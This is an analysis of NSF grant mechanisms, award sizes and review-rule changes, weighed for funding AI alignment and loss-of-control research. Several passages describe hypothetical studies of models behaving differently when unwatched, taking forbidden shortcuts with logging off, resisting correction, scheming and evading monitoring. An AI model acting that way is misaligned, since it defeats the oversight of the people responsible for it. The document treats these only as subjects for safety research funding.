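Researchers can propose an unusual idea to NSF without waiting for a call on the topic, such as *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF has several grant types for research that ordinary panels might review badly, and its staff can award some of them without outside review. If panels do mark down work on loss of control, these grants are the obvious alternative.

### The small grants that came first

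NSF started Small Grants for Exploratory Research in 1990. Program officers could use their own judgment to fund short proposals for untested ideas, or for work too urgent for the normal timetable, such as a survey of earthquake damage. In the program's later years, a grant could be as large as $200,000.

In *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) evaluated the program using citations, expert interviews and a survey. They judged it highly successful at producing transformative results but found that program officers hardly used it. NSF allowed officers to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on these grants, and they spent about 0.6 percent.

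Program officers who make so few small grants presumably pick only the ideas that impress them most, so the good results don't show how the grants would have done if program officers had spent the full 5 percent. They had reasons to hold back, though why they did is partly guesswork. The money came out of their ordinary budgets, so a small grant could mean turning down something a panel had recommended. They also had no panel reviews to point to if a project they had chosen on their own failed.

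In the 2000s the debate turned to whether reviewers were too cautious to support "transformative" research, meaning work that could overturn an accepted theory or open a new field. According to *Merit Review Process* (Rissi 2023), the National Science Board declared merit review an international "gold standard" in 2007 but also revised the description of Intellectual Merit to highlight transformational research. Two years later NSF replaced the small grants with EAGER, for exploratory work, and RAPID, for urgent work.

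### What the rules allow now

NSF's *Chapter II*, the part of the agency's guide on preparing proposals, still gives the outdated EAGER limit of $300,000. *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised it to $400,000, effective December 8, 2025, and raised the RAPID limit from $200,000 to $300,000. The durations stayed the same. Prices have risen by about half since NSF set the $300,000 EAGER limit in 2009, so the new maximum buys less than the original did.

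| | EAGER | RAPID | RAISE | Ideas Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Early work on untested, potentially transformative ideas | Work that can't wait, such as collecting data that will soon disappear | Bold projects that need money from more than one program or discipline | New projects on a topic NSF has chosen |
| First step | Short outline to a program officer | Short outline to a program officer | Short outline to at least two program officers | Two-page application to attend a workshop |
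| Outside review | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes, by the workshop's panel |
| Project description | 8 pages | 5 pages | 15 pages | 15 pages, if NSF invites a full proposal |
| Most money | $400,000 | $300,000 | $1 million | Set by each call |
| Longest duration | 2 years | 1 year | 5 years | Set by each call |

NSF staff make the final decision in every case, using the Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts criteria. EAGER, RAPID and RAISE are open to the organizations that can normally apply to NSF, which are mostly universities. An applicant sends an outline by email or through an online form, and can submit a proposal only after a program officer approves the outline in writing. The award limits include indirect costs, which pay for a university's buildings and administration. If a university charges 55 percent on top of research costs, a $400,000 EAGER award leaves about $258,000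 for the research.

### How an alignment project would fit

The study of whether models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching would have to shrink to fit an EAGER grant. Its team wanted $720,000 over three years, and an EAGER would cover little more than half of that over two years. The obvious cut is the third year's work on the models' internals.

Eligibility is a bigger problem. NSF doesn't want EAGER proposals for work that fits a regular program, and applicants must explain why theirs doesn't. The evaluation version of the study fits Robust Intelligence well, so a program officer should tell the team to apply there. The loss-of-control version has a better claim to EAGER funding because its premise is unusual, though its methods are not.

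A team applying for an EAGER gains by making its work sound radical, even if it would make the same work sound familiar to a review panel. If the team later needs a regular grant, it may have to return to the familiar framing.

NSF also says that EAGER grants are not for collecting preliminary data, which is what the loss-of-control version lacks. The distinction is hard to draw in practice, since the results of any exploratory study can support a later application. But the team would have to present its experiment as worth doing for its own sake, and couldn't say openly that it needed two years of results to convince a panel.

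EAGER, which funds untested ideas, is a much better fit for a project on supervising AI systems far more capable than today's. Much of the work would be theoretical and therefore fairly cheap. A program officer could fund it without persuading four reviewers that the project's stand-in for supervising such systems, perhaps a small model supervising a larger one, is good enough.

The team of a game theorist, a machine learning researcher and a philosopher could try RAISE, which has three conditions. The project must need substantial money from more than one program or discipline, it must promise transformational advances, and its likely discoveries must lie where disciplines meet and where ordinary or joint review might miss them. The team fits the last condition well, because specialists in any one field might overlook its main idea. Under RAISE, the team doesn't have to satisfy several panels,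 but it still needs two program officers to back the proposal and one university to submit all of it.

RAPID is the least likely fit, but AI safety proposals might occasionally qualify, for example if a company is about to withdraw a model that behaved strangely or if the records of an AI agent's misbehavior may not last. Proposals to study models that anyone can download wouldn't qualify, because those models will remain available. NSF also excludes events that were unexpected only because the applicant didn't know the timetable, so a team that overlooked a company's announced withdrawal date would probably be ineligible.

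NSF puts "EAGER:" or "RAISE:" at the front of each project's title, which makes these awards easy to list. Someone could compare the abstracts of those on deception, interpretability and alignment with the abstracts of ordinary awards. If the EAGER abstracts mentioned loss of control more often, that would suggest that staff are more open to the subject than panels are. If they didn't, program officers may have refused such projects, researchers may not have proposed any, or the abstracts may have described the work in other terms.

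### Inside an Ideas Lab

In an Ideas Lab, NSF selects participants before projects. For an Ideas Lab on personalized engineering learning, NSF offered $3 million over two years and expected to fund up to three teams with up to $1 million each. Proposals had to come from accredited US colleges and universities or other organizations named in the call. Some Ideas Labs have narrower eligibility rules. NSF's *Ideas Lab* call on research capacity at historically Black colleges and universities required the lead researcher to work full-time at the college that applied.

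Under NSF's general rules, the agency first appoints two panels of experts on the topic, one to advise on whom to invite and one to assess the ideas that emerge. Panelists can't take research money from the Ideas Lab or collaborate on its projects.

A professor who wants to attend an Ideas Lab writes two pages about their expertise, their interest in the topic, and personal qualities such as creativity, experience of teamwork and willingness to take risks. They add a biographical sketch and a few other documents, but no budget. NSF tells the professor whether they are invited and sends a summary of the panel's discussion, without individual reviews.

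At the workshop, facilitators help participants form teams across disciplines and develop ideas. Participants and panelists usually comment anonymously on the ideas during this process, so a team can fix a weakness the day someone notices it. The panel then writes a consensus report on each idea.

Within 7 to 14 days, program officers decide which teams may submit full proposals. They can invite all of them or none. An invited team has two months to write its proposal, which goes to program officers, the workshop panel and sometimes other outside reviewers. In the engineering example, no more than three teams could expect to receive a grant.

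The Ideas Lab format would suit questions about why AI systems accept correction. A game theorist could spend an afternoon explaining a simple model to a philosopher before anyone evaluated it, which no written review allows. The panel would also see why the team needed both researchers.

NSF has to choose an Ideas Lab's topic first, and people worried about AI risk have already failed to get their topic into the Convergence Accelerator. Because the panel writes its report by consensus, an idea whose premise divides the panel could still lose. Participants might also end up on a different project from the one they came for, such as someone who hoped to study AI scheming joining a team that tests chatbots for schools.

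### How much NSF uses these routes

According to Rissi, close to 98 percent of NSF proposals still went to outside reviewers in fiscal 2021. NSF made 11,344 awards that year at a funding rate of 26 percent, which implies about 43,600 proposals. Staff alone reviewed about 2 percent of these, or roughly 870.

Even if NSF had funded all 870 proposals, they would have been only about 8 percent of its awards. If each had also been an EAGER at the old limit of $300,000, they would have totaled about $260 million, or 3 percent of the roughly $8.5 billion NSF distributes in a year. The real shares were probably well below these, since the 870 would also include small requests for things like travel and meetings. The count may leave out a few EAGERs, because program officers can choose to get outside reviews for them.

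These routes are a small part of what NSF does, and funding limits only partly explain why. The number of RAPID awards jumped in fiscal 2020 because of pandemic research, so NSF staff can evidently make many such grants when they agree that a subject is urgent. It is unclear whether they would ever treat misbehaving AI agents the same way.

### Finding a program officer who says yes

An EAGER needs the approval of only one program officer. This helps divisive proposals, which a single skeptic can block on a panel. If five program officers could each fund a project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of liking it, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

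In practice, program officers' opinions aren't independent. Program officers in computing come from the same field as the reviewers they pick, and they have probably heard the same arguments about AI risk. Each also needs spare money and a relevant program. For a topic like scheming, an applicant might find two suitable officers instead of five, and the chance would fall to 19 percent.

Refusals at this stage are also hard to detect. When a program officer says no to an outline, no proposal exists yet, so the refusal doesn't appear in NSF's funding rates or in universities' archives of declined proposals. EAGER could therefore have a very high success rate even if program officers turned away most of the people who asked about it.

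NSF's loss of staff makes the effect of this arrangement harder to predict. Program officers have less time to read outlines from researchers they don't know. But reviewing an eight-page proposal internally takes much less work than organizing a panel, so a busy program officer might welcome more such proposals.

It isn't clear that giving program officers more power would improve NSF's choices in general. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, criticizes the agency for favoring overly conservative research. But after dozens of conversations with scientists about how NSF should work, Faherty found little hard evidence on whether reviewers or program officers should have more say. Wagner and Alexander's results favor program officers, but only for the few grants that program officers cared enough to make.

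### What happens when the money runs out

An EAGER lasts two years at most. Renewing it requires a proposal that goes through full outside review, so a researcher who initially avoided a skeptical panel may face one when seeking funding for a third year. A RAISE grant can't be renewed.

That could work well for the study of unwatched models. If the team found that models took forbidden shortcuts more than twice as often when logging was off, it would return with evidence that a software testing specialist could check. Reviewers could no longer say that the team had no data, though they might still doubt that the result had anything to do with losing control of AI.

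Projects like the one on supervising much more capable systems most need a way around the panel, but a short grant helps them least because they would have less to show for it. After two years, this project might have a theorem and some experiments with small models. The first grant would have tested the method but not the premise, so a reviewer could repeat the objection that nobody knows whether the results carry over.

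The two-year limit also affects which projects professors choose. A doctoral student usually needs funding for longer, so a professor has to find other money before taking one on or give the student work that another grant can support. A cautious professor will choose an exploratory project that can turn into ordinary research later, which for a team interested in scheming again means something close to reliability testing.

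### Shorter applications in 2026

When NSF released 12 new funding calls worth over $1.5 billion on August 17, 2026, it encouraged researchers to use its existing short-term grants more often to test novel ideas. It also said it would study whether faster funding and changes in proposal design lead to better and more ambitious science.

In September, Stone went further and wrote that NSF was expanding "short-duration grant pathways", building on EAGER and RAPID, with applications of only a few pages and rapid decisions. Stone argued that exploratory research "can often be derisked quickly and inexpensively". That is true of an experiment on models anyone can download, but a cheap test may settle very little about systems that don't exist.

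The biggest gain from short proposals might be attracting alignment researchers who now go straight to private funders, some of which decide within weeks. Suppose a full proposal takes 30 working days to write, a short one takes 6, and each has a one in four chance of success. A researcher would then spend an average of 120 days writing for each full grant won and 24 for each short one. Even if the full grant is worth $720,000 and the short one $400,000, the short one brings in almost three times as much money per day of writing.

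A shorter application could also hurt applicants motivated by catastrophic risk, because a few pages are enough to describe an experiment but hardly enough to persuade a doubter that people might lose control of AI. Whoever decides will have to rely on what they already believe about that risk. An applicant who expects this will probably write about testing AI agents and not mention catastrophe, just as they would for a panel.

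In describing the plan, Stone gave no funding limit for the new grants and didn't say whether outside experts would help choose them. On October 8, NSF followed the letter with plans for a series of new programs and an Office of Metascience, which will study how researchers respond to new ways of reviewing and funding science. The office could compare the topics people propose in short applications with those they send to panels, which would be more useful to researchers interested in loss of control than a count of grants.

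The plan also relies on program officers keeping their authority. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed giving political appointees the power to approve grant decisions, and letting agencies end active grants at any time if their priorities changed. NSF intended to align its own rules with the proposal but has backed away from that, as Eos' *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) reported on November 17. An extra approval would slow grants whose main attraction is speed. A researcher with an odd idea would also need two sympathetic people, one of them a political appointee.

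NSF was still revising its general rules in early December. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals but still faced calls to change its research security policies. The new rules will replace the guide whose supplement sets the $400,000 EAGER limit, so applicants planning for 2027 should check the limit again.

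## Award size and length against the cost of frontier-model research

An EAGER grant at its new maximum pays $200,000 a year, about the same as an ordinary NSF research grant. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are expensive to train and test. If NSF's grants are too small for that work, researchers might avoid some alignment topics even when no reviewer objects to them.

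### The size of an ordinary award

NSF's latest figures, in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), estimate that research grants in fiscal 2025 would average $192,400 a year for 3.0 years, or about $577,000 in total, with a median of $154,200 a year. For fiscal 2022, NSF put the average at $214,500 a year, the median at $164,700 and the duration at 3.1 years. The average annual award fell by about 10 percent in three years, before adjusting for inflation.

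The 2025 figures are planning estimates and could be off. NSF later counted 8,377 competitive awards of all kinds for that year, 13 percent more than planned. Monmouth University's *The National Science Foundation (Special Edition of The Grant Advocate)* gives a different average, $260,362, taken from NSF's financial report. The newsletter doesn't specify whether that is a yearly amount or which awards it covers, so the figure can't be compared with the $192,400.

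For fiscal 2027, NSF expects larger and slightly longer grants, averaging $218,800 a year for 3.2 years, but far fewer of them. NSF is assuming that Congress will accept a budget less than half the size of 2025's. Congress refused a similar cut for 2026, providing $8.75 billion when the administration had asked for $3.9 billion.

NSF caps projects under Future CoRe, its main computing call, at $1 million and four years, and discourages applicants from asking for more than $300,000 in any year. It expects to spend $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards, or roughly $470,000 to $700,000 each. An earlier version of the call had separate classes for small projects (up to $600,000 and three years) and medium ones (up to $1.2 million and four years). Merging them lowered the maximum award, but applicants no longer have to keep a project under $600,000 to compete as a small one.

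### What is left for computing

Most of a grant goes to overhead and people. Assume that a university again charges 55 percent for overhead (indirect costs), and that a doctoral student costs $60,000 a year in stipend, tuition and insurance, a month of the professor's summer salary costs $21,000 with benefits, and travel and publishing cost $6,000. These are round numbers, and real rates vary a good deal between universities. The table applies them to four yearly budgets, including the $240,000 requested for the hypothetical study of whether models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching.

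| | Median award | Average award | Unwatched models, two students | Future CoRe's yearly guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly award | $154,200 | $192,400 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Overhead | $54,700 | $68,300 | $85,200 | $106,500 |
| Doctoral students | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Professor's summer month | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Travel and publishing | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
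| Left for computing | $12,500 | $37,100 | $7,800 | $106,500 |

The average slightly understates the money available, because many universities don't charge overhead on tuition. If $20,000 of the student's cost were tuition, exempting it would free about $7,000 more.

A team can't cut salaries to fit a smaller grant, so nearly all of the loss comes out of its computing budget. With the same costs, the average 2022 award would have left $51,400 for computing. The award fell by 10 percent, but the money left for computing fell by 28 percent. The hypothetical team has an even tighter budget, because its second student costs more than the extra money from its larger award.

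If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, the $37,100 left from an average award pays for an eight-chip machine for about 64 days a year, and the invented team's $7,800 pays for about two weeks. Neither budget could cover a software engineer earning $150,000, whose salary, even before benefits, would exceed the $124,100 left from the average award after overhead.

Researchers can get some computing outside their grants. In August 2026 NSF announced regional hubs meant to give researchers, students and educators more access to computing. Free computing time also saves a team the overhead it would pay on rented computing. At a 55 percent overhead rate, a $10,000 rental bill costs the grant $15,500. But a wealthy university can't strengthen its application by promising to pay for the chips, because NSF prohibits voluntary commitments to share a project's cost.

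### Theory, downloadable models and the frontier

The average award in the table leaves about $111,000 for computing over three years. The next table compares that sum with the costs of six hypothetical studies. The prices are again assumptions, and a long agent task could easily cost several times more or less than the $5 used here. Open-weight models are those anyone can download.

| Study | Computing | Cost | Within $111,000? |
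|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model of an agent that resists correction | A few small simulations | $3,000 | Yes |
| Rare misbehavior in five open-weight models | 300,000 short tasks at 10 cents | $30,000 | Yes |
| Retraining copies of an open-weight model to see what makes it deceptive | 20 copies, each using eight chips for three days | $35,000 | Yes |
| Common misbehavior in a leading commercial model | 2,000 long tasks at $5 | $10,000 | Yes |
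| Rare misbehavior in a leading commercial model | 60,000 long tasks at $5 | $300,000 | No |
| Training a large model from the beginning | 10,000 chips for 90 days | $65 million | No |

An ordinary award easily covers theory, and it covers a good deal of work on open-weight models. It also covers modest tests of the strongest commercial models if the team is looking for common behaviors.

Catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 unwatched runs, plus as many watched ones for comparison. On a leading model, these runs would cost almost three times the computing budget of an average award. A Future CoRe project with $300,000 a year for three years and only one student could just afford them, but the team would have nothing left to investigate what it found.

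No ordinary award comes close to paying for the training run, which would use up nearly a quarter of Future CoRe's yearly budget and is probably small by the standards of a leading developer in 2026. Academics can train much smaller models and study how a behavior changes with size, but they then have to argue that the trend continues to models a thousand times larger. A reviewer who doubts that small models are a good guide to dangerous ones would doubt this argument for the same reason.

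### Do small grants favor near-term work?

The claim that small grants push researchers toward present-day problems is only partly right. The most speculative alignment research is often the cheapest, because a theorist studying how people could supervise a far more capable AI needs little besides time. Some near-term work is expensive. A roboticist who wants to test collision avoidance on real vehicles has to buy them, and could use up a small grant well before the theorist would.

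Small grants favor some subjects within experimental work. A study of everyday reliability can measure common failures with a few thousand runs, but a study of loss of control may need the 60,000 runs, and needs them on the strongest models, where the worrying behavior is most likely to appear. The same budget can therefore produce a convincing study of reliability and an inconclusive one of loss of control. A researcher who works this out before applying might well choose reliability.

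Falling prices are making this less of a problem. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of the rare-failure tests fell as fast, a study that costs $300,000 today would cost about $23,000 next year on a model of the same ability, which is well within an average award.

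But Epoch AI's estimate is for a fixed level of ability. By next year the companies will have stronger models, and testing those for rare failures may cost $300,000 again. Academics on ordinary grants could study last year's frontier models thoroughly but this year's only lightly. That research is still valuable if scheming looks much the same in successive models, but nobody knows whether it does. The work would be much less valuable if the most dangerous behavior appears only above some level of ability.

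Some of what these researchers need is also not for sale. A professor with unlimited funds couldn't have repeated Højmark and colleagues' experiment on saved versions of o3 without OpenAI's cooperation, because the company doesn't sell those versions. Anyone who wants to look inside a leading closed model for a signal that it detects that it is being watched has the same difficulty, because customers can buy only the model's answers. The company can also withdraw the model halfway through a three-year project.

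A larger award would help most with extensive testing and least with experiments that require a company's permission. For those experiments, an agreement between NSF and an AI developer to give grant recipients deeper access might help more than doubling the grant. But it would raise awkward questions about the researchers' independence, since the developer would have some influence over who studied its product.

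### Awards too short for foundational work

One complaint about NSF awards is that they end before foundational work has had a chance to succeed. The average award lasted 3.1 years in fiscal 2022 and an estimated 3.0 years in fiscal 2025, and a doctorate usually takes longer than that.

The useful period is even shorter because a professor has to look for the next grant before the current one ends. NSF estimated that it would fund 18 percent of research proposals in fiscal 2025, and under Future CoRe one person can take part in only two proposals in any 12 months. If each proposal has an independent 18 percent chance, a professor needs four to have better than even odds of winning at least one. Submitting four takes about a year and a half, and NSF then needs about six months to decide on the last one. To avoid a gap in funding, the professor would have to submit the first proposal about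 12 months into a three-year grant.

A five-year grant would postpone that first proposal until about 36 months in, tripling the time available to produce something. That makes a big difference to a theorist, who might spend the first year discovering that the obvious definition of "accepts correction" doesn't work. It matters less to a team testing current models, which could have publishable results within a few months. Short awards thus push researchers toward questions with quick answers. This seems to me a better argument than grant size that NSF's terms favor near-term work.

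Longer awards mean fewer new ones. At $200,000 a year per award, Future CoRe's $280 million pays for 467 new three-year awards or 280 new five-year ones. After several years, about 1,400 researchers would have a grant at any one time in either case, because those with five-year awards keep the money for longer. In the meantime, fewer people would receive awards, and newcomers to a small field like alignment would be affected first.

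### Decisions too slow for experiments

The other complaint is that NSF takes too long to decide. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives the average time from a complete proposal to a decision:

| Fiscal year | Average months to decision |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.83 |
| 2022 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 5.60 |
| 2024 | 5.87 |
| 2025 | 6.49 |

NSF's target for both 2026 and 2027 is 6.00 months. The agency lost many staff in 2025, which may explain that year's rise. Even if NSF meets the target, it will still be slightly slower than it was in 2024.

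These averages exclude the time before a researcher applies and after NSF approves the award. Future CoRe accepts proposals at any time, but NSF encourages applicants to submit by target dates in September and February so that a panel can consider their proposals in that cycle. Suppose a researcher thought of an experiment just after the February 2026 target date and applied in September. At the 2025 pace, the decision would come in late March 2027. If the work needed a new doctoral student, it might not start until September 2027, 19 months after the idea.

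AI companies release new leading models every few months, so any model named in the proposal would be out of date by the time the money arrives. A team can avoid this by promising to test whichever open-weight models are strongest at that point, but it is harder to protect a method that depends on how today's models work. For example, a plan to catch scheming by reading a model's written reasoning would work less well if that reasoning became less informative, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest it might.

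A theorist can usually wait six months without much harm, so faster decisions would mainly help experimenters. Longer awards would mainly help theorists, but they would also help some experimenters, because a team that already has five years of funding can start testing a new model the week it comes out if its plan is general enough.

### The August 2026 calls

NSF responded to both complaints in 2026. In the 12 calls it released on August 17, worth over $1.5 billion, NSF encouraged researchers to request up to five years of support "where scientifically justified", so that they would not have to produce incremental results to secure the next award. In September, Stone promised more opportunities to request "five years or longer". For researchers who need a quick answer, NSF pointed to its short grants.

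Most alignment researchers will get little from the longer awards for now. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) lists calls in biology, engineering, geosciences, mathematics and the physical sciences, but only one from the computing directorate: Expeditions in Computing, a competition for very large projects. Future CoRe isn't on the list, and its 2025 call limits awards to four years.

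A few alignment projects might fit other NSF calls. The mathematics call covers theoretical and applied work, so a theorist with a precise model of an agent that resists correction could apply, though reviewers might find the mathematics too simple. NSF says in its engineering call, *Electrical, Communications, and Computing Systems (ECCS)*, that proposals "need not promise a near-term product, deployment, or commercial outcome". That would help someone studying the control of future systems, if the project counted as engineering.

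NSF's *Expeditions in Computing (Expeditions)* (2026) is a much better fit by subject. It offers up to $15 million over seven years and asks for research agendas that look ahead at least a decade. Its suggested areas include theories of how systems "learn, generalize, and can be interpreted" and neuroscience-inspired approaches to steering behavior. The synopsis doesn't name AI safety, but a team studying model internals could apply without disguising its work. The long horizon would also make a proposal about systems that don't exist yet look less odd.

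A $15 million Expedition provides about $2.1 million a year. With the same overhead as before, and five professors who each have one student, roughly $950,000 a year would remain for computing, enough to rent about 36 chips all year. A team could test commercial models for rare failures and retrain hundreds of copies of smaller models, but it couldn't train a model near the frontier.

Few teams will win an Expeditions award, because NSF expects to make only two to four in each competition and holds a competition every other year. Preliminary proposals for the current round were due on December 2, 2026, and applicants had to plan for a start about 19 months later, in mid-2028. A team that missed the date has to wait until December 2028 to apply. Expeditions therefore gives a handful of groups long enough awards, but it makes the problem of slow decisions considerably worse.

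### X-Labs

NSF has another program, X-Labs, for work that is too big for a professor and a few students. It funds independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs working outside traditional institutions, and pays them as they reach agreed milestones. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for the program, separate from the $1.5 billion in the August calls.

An X-Lab could remove some of the limits of an ordinary grant. Its staff work full time, so it could employ the engineers that an average award is too small to pay for. If NSF spread the money evenly, the whole program would get $150 million a year. A lab with a few dozen staff might also negotiate access to a company's models more easily than a professor could.

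None of the five topics announced so far has AI safety in its title. The first two, announced in May, were instruments for sensing and imaging, and components for quantum systems. In September NSF added "Computation at the Limit of Physics", "From Sequence to Function" and a topic on AI for physical systems, and said these completed the 2026 topics. The topic on physical systems comes closest and might cover work on making robots behave safely, but an X-Lab devoted to scheming or loss of control would have no topic to apply under.

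The program's aims would also fit such a lab poorly. NSF wants X-Labs to turn early concepts and prototypes into commercially viable platforms that private investors can expand. Its announcement on sensing and imaging excludes fundamental research with no potential use in platform technologies. Other topics may have different exclusions, but a theory of why an AI system accepts correction would be hard to present as a platform under any of them.

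In September 2026 NSF asked the public to suggest further topics, so AI safety researchers can propose one again, as they did with the Convergence Accelerator in 2022. A lab that built shared tools for testing AI agents would suit the program, because companies that use agents would have reason to pay for the tests. The lab could test for attempts to evade monitoring as well as more ordinary failures. Research on supervising systems far more capable than today's has no obvious customer yet and would probably need a different source of long-term funding.

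## The review rules of December 2025

Most alignment researchers who apply to NSF will still need an ordinary grant, and in December 2025 NSF changed how it reviews proposals for these grants. NSF (2025) announced the changes to its staff in a December 1 memo. Under a public NSF notice, the changes that affect applicants took effect on December 8, a week before the date COSSA reported.

NSF changed the rules mainly because it had a backlog and too few staff. A 43-day government shutdown had left it with unreviewed proposals and canceled panels. It wanted to commit as much as possible of its 2026 budget by September 30, 2026, with fewer people. But according to NSF, each change originated in a staff survey in August 2025, before the shutdown, so the changes may well outlast the backlog.

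### What program officers can now do

A full proposal now needs only two reviews. The minimum used to be three, and a program officer who wanted fewer had to justify it in writing. If the program officer can't get two outside reviews, an NSF employee who knows the subject and has no conflict of interest can write one of the two. In the memo, NSF limited this to "rare circumstances". The public notice is worded more loosely, and a literal reading might allow both reviews to be internal. NSF's biology directorate requires at least two outside reviews, according to Neely.

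NSF requires at least two reviews and encouraged program officers to organize no more reviewing than they need to meet that minimum. This is awkward for interdisciplinary projects. For the hypothetical project on why models accept correction, two reviewers could cover machine learning, game theory and philosophy only if one of them knew two of the fields. The team might face fewer objections, but perhaps nobody would check a third of the work.

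Program officers can also settle more proposals without a panel discussion. They could already decline low-scoring proposals this way, but NSF now strongly encourages it and has overruled local policies against it. They can recommend an award without discussion too, if the written reviews support it well enough. Panelists no longer have the right to ask for a discussion of a proposal that the program officer has triaged, which let a reviewer who strongly supported an unpopular proposal defend it to the others.

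If a panel discusses a proposal, its summary should usually be only three to five sentences. The summary should still note any significant disagreement, but a team whose proposal is declined because the panel split over whether loss of control is plausible may get only one sentence about that split. The team will also see the individual reviews, but these may not explain why any panelist changed their mind during the discussion.

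NSF can now return a proposal without review if it has all the required parts but describes the research in too little detail for a reviewer to judge. The invented study of unwatched models should be safe because it specifies its tasks, models and comparisons. A proposal to develop a theory of supervising far more capable systems is at greater risk, since the researchers can't say in advance what most of the theory will look like. NSF also told program officers to make the most of automated tools that flag proposals for return. A proposal's subject won't matter if these tools check for missing documents, but an unusual topic could be a disadvantage if they assess how well a proposal fits a call.

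NSF now discourages program officers from negotiating with applicants before an award, except when the funding decision or legal compliance requires it. This could reduce reframing, because program officers have less opportunity to ask a team to drop its more speculative aims. But NSF also ended local policies that required applicants to respond to their reviews, so the team may lose a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

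NSF also raised, from $100,000 to $200,000, the limit on what program officers can award for a conference or workshop without outside review. The 2022 Berkeley workshop on provably safe AI would have fallen under even the old limit.

### The arithmetic of two reviews

In a hypothetical example, NSF funds a proposal only if every reviewer favors it, and the reviewers decide independently. Half of all possible reviewers would favor a divisive proposal, and nine in ten would favor an uncontroversial one.

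| Chance that each reviewer is favorable | Funded with three reviews | Funded with two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (divisive) | 12.5% | 25% |
| 70% | 34% | 49% |
| 90% (safe) | 73% | 81% |

Removing one reviewer doubles the divisive proposal's chance but raises the safe one's by only about a tenth.

NSF can't fund more proposals just because more of them pass. Suppose a program receives 50 proposals of each type, has money for 20 in total, and picks at random among those that pass. With three reviews, about 43 pass and the program funds about three divisive proposals. With two reviews, 53 pass and it funds about five. A divisive proposal's chance of funding then rises from about 6 to 9 percent, which is smaller than the original gain but still substantial.

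Triage of low scores could cancel the gain. Budget limits aside, if panels under the old rules discussed every proposal with two favorable reviews and one unfavorable one, and rescued a third of them, discussion would help the divisive proposal. It would get that mix of reviews 37.5 percent of the time, so discussion would raise its chance from 12.5 to 25 percent. If the program officer declines anything with an unfavorable review under the new rules, its chance is still 25 percent.

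This break-even point is the same for every proposal. If each reviewer is favorable with probability *p*, and panels rescue a fraction *r* of the two-to-one proposals, a proposal's chance is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)*r* under the old rules and *p*² under the new ones. These are equal when *r* is one third. If panels used to rescue half, the divisive proposal's chance falls from 31 to 25 percent and the safe one's from 85 to 81. NSF doesn't seem to have published how often panels rescued two-to-one proposals.

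A program officer can preserve the gain by sending proposals with split reviews for discussion instead of declining them. Neely reports that the biology directorate plans to use panels for proposals with variable scores. Alignment researchers would benefit if the computing directorate did the same.

The example also assumes that reviewers disagree at random. If a program officer picks both reviewers from a group that thinks alike about AI risk, they will probably agree about the proposal, and a third reviewer from the same group would have changed little.

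### Program officers and the Chief Science Officer

The program officer's own opinion matters more under these rules. If the program officer writes one of the two reviews, the divisive proposal has a 50 percent chance with a sympathetic program officer, because it needs only one favorable outside reviewer, and no chance with a skeptical one. If half of program officers are sympathetic, the average is 25 percent, the same as with two outside reviewers, but the outcome depends much more on one person.

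Awards without discussion could also help, because a sympathetic program officer with two good reviews might recommend a proposal on scheming before a skeptic on the panel could change anyone's mind. In Lane and colleagues' experiments, seeing lower scores from others led reviewers to lower their own.

NSF justified its reliance on program officers by writing that they "generally have the technical knowledge and the expertise necessary" to make recommendations. They may be less likely to have that expertise in alignment, which is a small field that changes quickly.

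Program officers can only recommend awards. An August 2025 executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, directs agencies to have senior appointees check that grants fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. NSF wrote in the memo that, to comply, its Chief Science Officer must also approve recommended awards before they go to the grants office. NSF mentioned this only for conferences and workshops, but it described the approval as "still" required, which suggests that it already applied more widely.

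This check can remove awards but can't rescue a proposal that a program officer declined. If the Chief Science Officer approved only half of the recommended awards on loss of control, the divisive proposal's chance would fall from 25 percent back to 12.5 percent. There is no public evidence that this has happened to AI safety research. But applicants now have another reader, who may care more about national priorities than about experimental design. They could present loss of control as a matter of national security, which distorts their motive less than presenting it as a matter of everyday reliability.

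### Critics and NSF's reply

McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that some critics thought the changes might make NSF worse at selecting the best proposals. The correlation between two sets of reviewers would fall from about 0.56 with three reviewers per set to 0.46 with two, by the formula applied earlier to the 1981 study of NSF reviewers. One program officer, quoted in Briefly's *NSF softens grant-review rules to cope with backlog*, welcomed "a little more flexibility", especially for proposals that don't meet basic criteria, but also had reservations.

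Monmouth University warned its researchers that having fewer reviewers would put more emphasis on clarity and program fit "over speculative potential". It also expected an internal reviewer to pull decisions toward NSF's priorities. Both are predictions, and on arithmetic alone, divisive proposals should do better with only two reviews. Monmouth could still be right if program officers mostly use their new freedom to decline proposals quickly.

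NSF's spokesperson, Mike England, told Inside Higher Ed (2025) that the changes would reduce administrative work and help with the backlog "while maintaining the rigor of the external merit review process". NSF also promised in the memo not to replace or remove outside review. Neither statement addresses the objection that outcomes depend more on chance with two reviewers than with three.

### Fewer awards to compete for

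The effect of the new rules is hard to see because NSF has also been making far fewer awards. The table combines counts from *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) and *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). Both relied on Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

| | Average, fiscal 2021–24 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
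|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF, full year | 11,380 | 8,650 | 6,200 by September 17 |
| All of NSF, by early July | 5,865 | 3,744 | 2,179 |
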